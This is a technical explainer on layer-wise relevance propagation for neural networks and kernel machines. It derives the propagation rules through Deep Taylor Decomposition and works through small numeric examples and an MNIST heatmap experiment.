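# Layer-wise relevance propagation for kernel machines and recurrent networks, and its justification by Deep Taylor Decomposition

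## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. It is a form of feature attribution, which assigns a number to every feature of the input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a text. The number is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. LRP divides the model's output score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until the whole score is distributed over the input features. The share that a neuron or feature receives is its relevance.

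*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers based on neural networks or kernel machines. Bach, Binder and colleagues wanted people to be able to check what a classifier relied on. For instance, their heatmaps for an aeroplane detector suggested that blue sky around the plane raised the score.

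In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the output. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues use this decomposition as the pattern for explaining more complex models. The weight alone, which is also the derivative, would explain a particular score poorly, because a feature absent from the input contributes nothing even if its weight is large. Nonlinear models don't directly provide such a term for each feature.

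### The two kinds of model

A neural network computes its output in layers. In the networks for which LRP is best understood, each neuron $k$ takes a weighted sum of the activations $a_j$ in the layer below and cuts it off at zero:

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k).$$

The cut-off function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron with $z_k > 0$ is active and passes the sum on unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. The constant $b_k$ is the neuron's bias.

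A kernel machine has no such layers. It keeps some of its training examples, the support vectors $x_i$, and scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to them:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of the stored example (+1 or −1), $\alpha_i$ is a weight learned in training, and the kernel $k$ measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/\sigma)$, which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The best-known kernel machine is the support vector machine (SVM).

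### Constraints first, rules second

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints, and any procedure that meets them counts. Let $j$ stand for the neurons of one layer and $k$ for those of the layer above. Each upper neuron sends a message $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ to every neuron that feeds it, subject to

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

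So each neuron passes down exactly the relevance it has received. If the output neuron's relevance is the score $f(x)$, the relevances in each layer therefore sum to $f(x)$, a property called conservation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to Kirchhoff's law, under which electrical current balances at each node and therefore across the whole circuit.

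Conservation alone is a weak requirement, as a counterexample in the 2015 paper shows. It divides a linear classifier's score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. If the terms are +6 and −1, the score is 5, and the features receive about 4.3 and 0.7. These shares add up to the score, but the feature that lowered the score appears to support it. Layer-wise relevance propagation therefore also needs a propagation rule, which is a formula for dividing a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it.

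The basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each lower neuron added to the sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k .$$

A network small enough to work by hand shows what this does. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = 1, \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2 = 5.$$

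The output is the sum of 3 from $h_1$ and 2 from $h_2$, so those are the hidden relevances. The input to $h_1$ is 1 from $x_1$ plus 2 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 divides into 1 and 2. The input to $h_2$ is −1 from $x_1$ plus 2 from $x_2$, which makes 1, so its relevance of 2 divides into −2 and 4. Adding the messages gives $x_1$ a relevance of $1 - 2 = -1$ and $x_2$ a relevance of $2 + 4 = 6$, which sum to the output of 5.

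### Why LRP-0 is gradient × input

A method called gradient × input gives the same two numbers in fewer steps. It multiplies the derivative of $f$ with respect to each input by that input. The derivative is $1 - 2 = -1$ for $x_1$ and $1 + 2 = 3$ for $x_2$, so the products are −1 and 6. The agreement with LRP-0 is not a coincidence of this example.

To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$, with $c = 1$ at the output. Put this into LRP-0. For an active neuron $a_k$ equals $z_k$, so the two cancel. For an inactive one $a_k$ is zero, and it passes nothing down. What is left is

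$$c_j = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, c_k ,$$

which is the chain rule for derivatives in a ReLU network. At the input layer $c_i$ is therefore $\partial f/\partial x_i$, and $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, worked out this cancellation, and Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, state it as a proposition for ReLU networks without biases.

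Shrikumar and colleagues' argument still holds with biases, as long as the denominator includes them, as $z_k$ does above, but relevance is no longer conserved over the inputs. If $h_1$ has a bias of 1, the output rises to 6, but the inputs still receive −1 and 6, which sum to 5. The remaining 1 goes to the bias. The argument depends more on the ReLU. With another activation function, the ratio $a_k/z_k$ replaces the derivative. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when $z_k$ is zero, so this ratio grows without limit as $z_k$ approaches zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with sigmoid and softplus units.

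The equality means that the most natural LRP rule adds nothing to a method anyone can run with standard software, and has the same faults. In deep networks, the gradient varies far more than the function does. Samek and colleagues fed the image classifier VGG-16 consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. The other rules deliberately depart from the gradient. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) accordingly treats LRP as a modified gradient, in which the backward pass follows the same edges as the chain rule but uses a different factor on each edge.

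### The other rules

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of $z_k$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k .$$

Bach and colleagues introduced $\varepsilon$ because the fraction in LRP-0 can grow without bound when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The constant absorbs some relevance, proportionally more from neurons whose sum is small. In the example, setting $\varepsilon = 1$ in the lower layer removes a quarter of $h_1$'s relevance and half of $h_2$'s. On a network trained on ImageNet, Bach and colleagues got the finest-grained heatmaps, with the most negative relevance, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $\varepsilon = 100$ the heatmaps were coarser and mostly positive.

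The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Leave out biases, write $u_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for what neuron $j$ adds to the sum inside neuron $k$, and let the superscripts $+$ and $-$ mark the positive and negative parts of a number. Neuron $j$ then has one share of the positive contributions to $k$ and another of the negative ones:

$$p_{jk} = \frac{u_{jk}^+}{\sum_i u_{ik}^+}, \qquad n_{jk} = \frac{u_{jk}^-}{\sum_i u_{ik}^-}.$$

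The rule weighs the two shares against each other:

$$R_j = \sum_k (\alpha\, p_{jk} - \beta\, n_{jk})\, R_k , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0.$$

The 2015 paper gives $\beta$ the opposite sign and so requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$. The two parameters control how much negative relevance can appear. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a positive prediction produces no negative relevance, because only contributions that excited the neuron count. Montavon and colleagues report that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on the CaffeNet image classifier, while $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

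The gamma rule came later, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It keeps both signs in one fraction but strengthens the positive weights, by replacing each weight with $\hat w_{jk} = (1 + \gamma)\, w_{jk}$ if it is positive and leaving it unchanged otherwise. Each neuron then divides its relevance in proportion to the new contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j \hat w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i \hat w_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

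At $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. Applied to the lower layer of the example, with hidden relevances of 3 and 2 throughout, the rules give these results:

| Rule in the lower layer | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −0.25 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
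| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.33 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The model and the input are the same in every row. Whether $x_1$ counts as evidence for or against the prediction depends on $\gamma$, and the sign of its relevance changes at $\gamma = 1/2$. We can't use conservation to decide which sign is right, because four of the five rows satisfy it.

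An LRP rule can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. For example, a network with three hidden neurons can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which doesn't depend on $x_1$. LRP-0 gives $x_1$ zero relevance. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ ignores the subtracted term, so at the input (1, 2) it assigns $x_1$ a third of the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as a general weakness of LRP under certain rules.

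In practice, users mix rules. Samek and colleagues use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output of an image classifier, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below, where LRP-0 is noisiest. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, such combinations track the model's behaviour better than any single rule. This finding is empirical, and testing it requires a standard outside LRP.

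### Two rival attributions and a test

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the change in each feature. In the small network, both hidden neurons stay active along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so the line lies in one linear region, a connected set of inputs on which a ReLU network has a constant gradient. The average therefore equals the gradient at (1, 2), and the attributions are again −1 and 6. Samek and colleagues prove that the average equals the gradient at the input for every ReLU network without biases when the reference is zero.

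Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the features. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature is added to each subset of the other features. With absent features set to zero, adding $x_1$ to the small network raises the output from 0 to 1 when $x_2$ is absent and lowers it from 6 to 5 when $x_2$ is present, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 5. The gamma rule gives the same values at $\gamma = 0.5$. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger $\gamma$, especially in the lower layers, brings explanations closer to Shapley values in practice, though in this example any $\gamma$ above 0.5 overshoots them.

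Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for images because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues measured 204 explanations per second for LRP and 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

Pixel-flipping tests an explanation by removing features in order of claimed relevance, highest first, and recording how fast the output falls. A steep drop counts in the explanation's favour. Bach and colleagues first ran the test on handwritten digits by inverting pixels. The score of the correct digit fell sharply when they began with the most relevant pixels and only slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Because the test uses only the ranking, and every row of the table above ranks $x_2$ over $x_1$, all five rows produce the same curve (5, then 1, then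 0) despite their different relevance scores for $x_1$.

### What the 2015 rules left open

The rules had worked well in experiments, but nobody had derived them from an underlying principle. In their discussion, Bach and colleagues acknowledged the "heuristic nature" of their proposals and asked whether messages proportional to weighted activations had an analytical justification. Without one, a user can choose among the rules in the table only by taste and by tests like pixel-flipping. Members of the same group later answered with Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework that obtains propagation rules from Taylor expansions at single neurons.

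The other gap concerned models that are not stacks of ReLU layers. All the rules above need a weighted sum whose terms belong to separate neurons. A Gaussian kernel applies an exponential to a distance computed over all features, so there is no weight $w_{jk}$ by which to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues gave an exact decomposition only for kernels that are already sums over features, and approximated the rest. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time, multiplies neurons together, and there is no obvious way to divide the relevance of a product between its two factors. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a summary by the group that developed the method, lists recurrent networks, one-class SVMs (kernel machines that detect outliers) and k-means clustering among the later extensions. Each required rules that the 2015 paper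 did not contain.

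## How does Deep Taylor Decomposition derive the rules?

A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a chosen point, using the function's value and derivatives there. If it stops after the first derivatives, it consists of a constant and one term per input feature, so it has the form of a feature attribution. Bach and colleagues described such an expansion of the whole classifier as an alternative to LRP. Later the same year, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) connected the two approaches in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Their method, Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), makes one small expansion at each neuron.

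### Expanding the whole model

Let $f$ be the model's output, $x$ the input whose prediction needs explaining, and $\tilde x$ a root point, which is another input with $f(\tilde x) = 0$. Because the constant term is zero at a root, the expansion reads

$$f(x) = \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x} (x_i - \tilde x_i) + \varepsilon .$$

Taylor decomposition takes the $i$-th term of the sum as the relevance of feature $i$. The remainder $\varepsilon$ holds all the higher-order terms, which the method leaves out because most of them involve several features and are hard to divide among those features. The idea predates its use on images. Montavon and colleagues trace it to econometrics, where Bazen and Joutard described it as a nonlinear generalization of Oaxaca's method for linear models.

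The meaning of a root depends on how the output is interpreted. Bach and colleagues considered classifiers with a decision threshold at zero, where a root is an input on which the classifier is maximally uncertain. In DTD, the output is never negative and measures how much of some object is present, so a root is an input without the object. A good root removes what the model detected and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. Their root is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so the difference $x - \tilde x$ contains only the building.

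The relevance each feature receives depends heavily on the root. Take the product $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. At the root (0, 3), the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 0, so $x_1$ receives $3 \cdot 2 = 6$ and $x_2$ receives nothing. At the root (2, 0), $x_2$ receives 6 and $x_1$ receives nothing. The origin is also a root, but both derivatives are zero there, so neither feature receives any relevance and the whole output is left in the remainder.

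The usual choice is the root nearest to $x$, because the approximation is most accurate close to the point of expansion. It has another attraction. Where a smooth function passes through zero, the gradient at the nearest root points straight towards $x$ (if $f(x)$ is positive), so no feature gets negative relevance. But the nearest root causes trouble in practice:

- Finding it means minimizing the distance to $x$ subject to $f = 0$. This takes many evaluations of the model, and because the problem is generally not convex, the search may fail.
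- The remainder is usually not zero, so the relevances don't add up to the output.
- The root may be useless as a comparison. In the journal version of the paper, published in 2017, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, add that in large networks the nearest roots are "often imperceptibly different" from the input. Instead of a photograph without the building, the search returns the same photograph with some faint noise.

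Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, see a more general problem behind these. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each region may be tiny, leaving few usable roots.

The expansion is exact for one class of models, ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the ray from the origin to $x$. Montavon and colleagues place the root on this ray at $\epsilon x$ and let $\epsilon$ shrink to zero. The expansion then has no remainder, and the relevances are $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. But this is gradient × input again, and it is noisy because the gradient of a deep network is noisy.

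A still simpler method is sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by its squared derivative $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$ at the input. Montavon and colleagues show that this is also a Taylor expansion, at a point a tiny step downhill from $x$. Since $f$ is almost the same there, nearly all of the output stays in the constant term, which the method doesn't distribute among the features. The scores therefore measure how strongly small changes in each feature would affect the output, but don't explain its actual size.

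### One expansion per neuron

The difficulties above come from $f$ being a complicated function of many inputs. A single neuron is a simple function of the layer below, and its roots are easy to write down. DTD therefore works backwards through the network. Suppose that neuron $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$, and that $R_j$ is a known function of the lower-layer values $x_i$. DTD picks a root $\tilde x^{(j)}$ of that function and expands there:

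$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left.\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x^{(j)}} \left(x_i - \tilde x_i^{(j)}\right), \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

These are the messages of layer-wise relevance propagation. If all the remainders are zero, each neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it received, so the whole procedure conserves relevance.

The superscript on the root indicates that DTD uses a separate root for each neuron as that neuron's reference, and these roots need not be consistent with one another. Whole-model Taylor decomposition instead uses one alternative input as the reference for the entire explanation.

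### The one-layer network

Montavon and colleagues derived their rules for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, which they call the detection layer, followed by an output neuron that adds up their activations:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad f(x) = \sum_j a_j, \qquad b_j \le 0 .$$

The condition on the biases guarantees that the network has a root, since every neuron outputs zero when all inputs are zero. A network with a positive bias may have no root. For instance, the neuron $\max(0, x_1 + 1)$ never outputs zero if $x_1$ can't be negative.

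The first step divides the output among the detection neurons. The relevance of the output neuron is $\sum_j a_j$, so a root is any set of activations $\tilde a_j$ that sums to zero. There are infinitely many of these, and they give different answers. With activations 3 and 1, the root (1, −1) would assign relevance 2 to each neuron. But ReLU neurons can't output −1. If the root must consist of values that the neurons could produce, the only candidate is the one with every activation at zero. The derivative of the sum with respect to each activation is 1, so the expansion gives

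$$R_j = 1 \cdot (a_j - 0) = a_j .$$

Each detection neuron receives its own activation as relevance, and no remainder is left because a sum is linear.

This result makes the second step possible. Since $R_j = a_j$, the relevance of a hidden neuron is an exactly known function of the inputs:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

In a deeper network $R_j$ would also depend on the layers above, and the derivation would need a further assumption.

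If neuron $j$ is inactive, the input is already a root and the neuron has nothing to pass down. If it is active, its nearest roots lie where the weighted sum just reaches zero, on the hyperplane $\sum_i \tilde x_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$. To reach the hyperplane, start at $x$ and move against some search direction $v$, so that $\tilde x = x - t v$. The weighted sum starts at $R_j$ and falls by $t \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$, so it reaches zero at

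$$t = \frac{R_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}} .$$

One more detail concerns the derivative at that point. A function that never goes below zero has a minimum at each of its roots. If it is smooth, its gradient there is zero and the expansion returns nothing, as happened at the origin in the product example. A ReLU has a kink at the hyperplane instead, with slope zero on one side and slope $w_{ij}$ on the other. As Sixt and Landgraf spell out, DTD uses the slope from the active side. Multiplying $w_{ij}$ by the distance moved, $t v_i$, gives

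$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

The remaining step is to choose $v$. The function is linear from $x$ to the hyperplane, so the expansion has no remainder and the fractions sum to 1 for every direction that reaches the hyperplane. Conservation therefore does not help to choose among these directions. The fractions also exclude the bias, so the inputs receive all the relevance, whereas in LRP-0 as defined earlier, the denominator includes the bias, which keeps a share.

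### Three ways to search for a root

Montavon and colleagues choose the direction according to the values that the inputs can take.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, DTD uses the nearest root. The shortest way to a hyperplane runs at right angles to it, along the weight vector, so $v_i = w_{ij}$. This gives the $w^2$-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\lVert w_j \rVert^2} .$$

Here $\lVert w_j \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights into neuron $j$. The fraction contains only weights, so the neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every input. The explanation still varies between inputs because the amount of relevance to divide, $R_j$, varies.

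If the inputs can't be negative, as when they come from a lower ReLU layer, the nearest root may be impossible. For a neuron that adds its two inputs, the nearest root to (3, 1) is (1, −1). DTD then searches only along a segment that stays inside the allowed region. At the far end of the segment, every input with a positive weight is zero and every other input keeps its value. Nothing there excites the neuron and its bias is at most zero, so it must be off, and the segment must contain a root. The search direction is $x_i$ for inputs with positive weights and zero for the rest. The result is the $z^+$-rule:

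$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j .$$

This is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which Bach and colleagues had offered as one setting among many. In the expansion, this setting corresponds to reducing all the excitatory inputs by the same proportion until the neuron switches off, while leaving the inhibitory ones unchanged.

Pixels have a lower limit $l_i \le 0$ and an upper limit $h_i \ge 0$. For these, the far end of the segment puts each pixel at the limit that suits the neuron least, which is $l_i$ if its weight is positive and $h_i$ if its weight is negative. The neuron must again be off there. The direction is $x$ minus this worst case. Multiplying it by the weights gives pixel $i$ the amount

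$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^- ,$$

and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to these amounts ($\mathcal B$ stands for the box of allowed values):

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} .$$

The limits add constant terms to the denominator, as $\varepsilon$ does in the epsilon rule, but their purpose here is to prevent negative relevance.

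The supplement to the 2015 paper also derives a fourth rule by searching along the straight line from $x$ to the origin, with $v_i = x_i$. This $z$-rule is LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator. The search stays within all three kinds of input range, but the rule can produce negative relevance. Sixt and Landgraf show that the later gamma rule fits the same scheme. Its search direction is also the input, but with the components that have positive weights multiplied by $1 + \gamma$. Increasing $\gamma$ therefore turns the search away from the origin and towards the $z^+$ root.

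### What the propositions guarantee

Montavon and colleagues call an explanation conservative if its relevances sum to the output, positive if none is below zero, and consistent if both hold. For the one-layer network with biases at or below zero, they prove that the $w^2$-rule is consistent for all inputs, the $z^+$-rule for non-negative inputs, and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule for inputs inside the box.

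In the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, the first product in $q_{ij}$ has two non-negative factors and the second has two non-positive factors, so $q_{ij}$ can't be negative. The neuron's relevance $R_j = a_j$ isn't negative either, so every message is at least zero. The fractions $q_{ij} / \sum_{i'} q_{i'j}$ sum to 1 for each neuron, so its messages sum to $R_j$, and adding over all neurons gives $f(x)$.

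The only remaining case is the one where every $q_{ij}$ of a neuron is zero, which leaves the fraction undefined. Each pixel with a nonzero weight is then at the limit that minimises $x_i w_{ij}$. Since $l_i \le 0 \le h_i$, every $x_i w_{ij}$ is at most zero. The bias is also at most zero, so the neuron is off and has no relevance to redistribute. With a positive bias, this last step would fail because the neuron could be active with no input to which its relevance could be assigned. The other two proofs have the same form, with $w_{ij}^2$ or $x_i w_{ij}^+$ in place of $q_{ij}$.

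If the output is zero, consistency requires every relevance to be zero, so the heatmap is blank. Without positivity, large positive and negative relevances that cancel would be equally acceptable.

But consistency is easy to satisfy. Montavon and colleagues point out that, for any model with a non-negative output, a heatmap is consistent if it spreads the output evenly over all pixels, or even if it assigns the entire output to the first pixel. They conclude that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that its meaning has to come from how the algorithm produces it. The case for the new rules therefore depends more on the Taylor expansion and its roots than on the propositions.

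Positivity is also a substantive assumption because it treats the model as "devoid of contradictory evidence", in the paper's words. A rule that never returns a negative number can't show a user which inputs counted against a prediction.

### One neuron, four roots

A single neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias shows how much the relevance of each input depends on the choice of root. At the input (2, 1) its activation is $2 - 1 = 1$, and its roots lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. For the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, let both inputs range from 0 to 2.

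| Rule | Search direction | Root | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $z^+$ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| $z^{\mathcal B}$ | (2, −1) | (4/3, 4/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $z$ (towards the origin) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |

All four rows sum to 1. The second input inhibits the neuron, yet its relevance is positive in two rows, zero in one and negative in the other. The sign varies because each relevance compares the input's actual value with its value at the root. The actual value of $x_2$ is 1. At the $w^2$ root $x_2$ is 1.5, so the actual input inhibits the neuron less than it would at the root, and its relevance is positive. The $z^+$ root leaves $x_2$ at 1, so its relevance is zero. At the origin $x_2$ is 0, so the actual input inhibits the neuron more than it would at the root, and its relevance is negative.

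The four rows therefore explain the output relative to four different roots, and a heatmap doesn't show which root was used. The input range doesn't single out one root either, because all four lie inside the box from 0 to 2. Sixt and Landgraf object more generally that the input domain does not determine a unique root. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016) proposes a different basis for choosing the root, and treats the search direction as an assumption about which part of the data is signal and which part is noise.

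Sixt and Landgraf also object that the origin is not a valid point of expansion, and they are right. Montavon and colleagues introduced the condition on the biases so that the origin would be a root. But if the bias is −0.5, the weighted sum at the origin is −0.5, so the neuron is off and has zero gradient, and expanding there would give both inputs a relevance of zero. The derivation of the $z$-rule still holds, because it uses the nearest root on the segment between the origin and the input, and the origin only has to guarantee that this segment contains a root. With this bias, that root is (1, 0.5), and the relevances are 1 and −0.5, which sum to the activation of 0.5.

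In a network with more than one neuron, each neuron can have a different root. The network from the previous section, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, has the required form once the factor 2 moves inside the second ReLU. At the input (1, 2), the two neurons have relevances of 3 and 2. The $z^+$-rule uses the root (0, 0) for the first neuron and (1, 1) for the second, so the explanation combines comparisons with two different inputs. The rule gives a total of 1 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$, as in the alpha-beta row of the earlier table. The $w^2$-rule gives 2.5 to each variable, and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, again with limits of 0 and 2, gives about 1.67 to $x_1$ and 3.33 to $x_2$.

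### The handwritten-digit experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a one-layer network trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each image was 28 by 56 pixels and showed two digits side by side. The network had to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3; the other was a distractor from 4 to 9. It had 400 hidden neurons, with biases kept at or below zero during training. The target output was 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 if not. Training with fixed targets tends to give all positive examples roughly the same total relevance, which makes their heatmaps comparable.

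The experiment compared sensitivity analysis, Taylor decomposition of the whole network at the nearest root, DTD with the $w^2$-rule, and DTD with the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule. Pixel values ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, so the $z^+$-rule, which needs non-negative inputs, did not apply. The nearest-root method treated the closest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value as the root.

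All four methods put most of the relevance on the digit the network had to detect. Sensitivity analysis gave patchy heatmaps, with considerable relevance at the border of the image, where there is no information. Nearest-root Taylor decomposition was selective but missed parts of the digit. The $w^2$ heatmaps looked similar but blurred, and did not quite line up with the strokes. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ heatmaps were also blurred, but covered the whole digit and lined up well.

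The two DTD rules give different results because the $w^2$-rule distributes a neuron's relevance according to its weights alone, while the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule also uses the pixel values. Under the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, a fully white pixel (ink) receives relevance only from neurons that weight it positively, and a fully black pixel (blank space) only from neurons that weight it negatively.

To test conservation, Montavon and colleagues plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for each method. If a method is conservative, every point lies on the diagonal. They also used histograms of the individual relevances to check for negative values. Both DTD rules conserved relevance and gave no negative values. Nearest-root Taylor decomposition gave mostly positive values but lost a large fraction of the relevance. The sum of sensitivity analysis scores has no particular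 meaning, and only their relative sizes can be compared. The histograms also showed that the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule spread relevance over more pixels than the nearest-root methods did, with fewer very high values.

The nearest-root method could not avoid this loss, because a sum of ReLU neurons is convex and a convex function never lies below its tangents. The first-order terms can therefore add up to at most $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$, which here is about nine tenths of the output. Their sum is even smaller when some neurons are active at $x$ but off at the root, because those neurons have zero gradient at the root and their contribution goes into the remainder. DTD avoids this by giving each active neuron a root at its own kink.

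The two DTD rules were also certain to succeed, because the propositions already guaranteed it for this kind of network. The plots confirm that the code implements the formulas. The evidence about quality comes from the heatmaps, which the researchers judged by eye, without a pixel-flipping test. The journal version replaces this experiment with one on a two-layer network.

The supplement compares DTD with the older LRP rules on the same network and on deeper ones. The best LRP parameters varied between settings. For example, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ suited CaffeNet but produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. DTD has no such parameters to tune, and its heatmaps looked similar in every setting, but the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that LRP was superior in these respects and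 leave the reason to future work.

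## What must be assumed to carry the derivation through a deep network?

In the one-layer network, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, so DTD can expand a formula that it knows exactly. A second layer is enough to break this. Take the two hidden neurons from the earlier example, again at the input (1, 2), and feed them into another ReLU:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = 1, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) = 2.$$

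The $z^+$-rule assigns the whole output to $h_1$, because $h_2$ only inhibits. So $h_1$ has an activation of 3 but a relevance of 2, and that relevance also depends on $h_2$. For inputs near (1, 2), the relevance to be expanded is $2x_1$, but the formulas for the one-layer network expand the activation, $x_1 + x_2$.

In a deep network, the relevance of a neuron near the input depends on all the layers above it. Searching for roots of this relevance function would bring back the difficulties of expanding the whole model. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace a neuron's true relevance with a relevance model, which is a simple function of the activations in the layer below. They propose two such models, both with the same form as the one-layer network so that its rules apply again.

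### A trained relevance model

Their networks alternate between detection neurons and pooling units, which combine several detection neurons into one number. Let $a_i$ be the inputs to such a block, $j$ its detection neurons, $k$ a pooling unit, and $l$ the detection neurons of the next block up. The min-max relevance model predicts the relevance of unit $k$ with a small network of its own:

$$y_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i v_{ij} + \theta_j\Big), \qquad \hat R_k = \sum_j y_j, \qquad \theta_j = \min\Big(0, \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + \delta_j\Big).$$

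Training adjusts the weights $v$ and the constants $\delta_j$ to minimize the mean squared difference between $\hat R_k$ and the true relevance $R_k$. The bias $\theta_j$ carries information down from the upper layers. A neuron that detects strokes responds to the strokes of any digit, so only the relevances $R_l$ can indicate which strokes belong to the digit the network is meant to detect. If nothing relevant above matches the feature, $\theta_j$ is strongly negative and keeps $y_j$ at zero.

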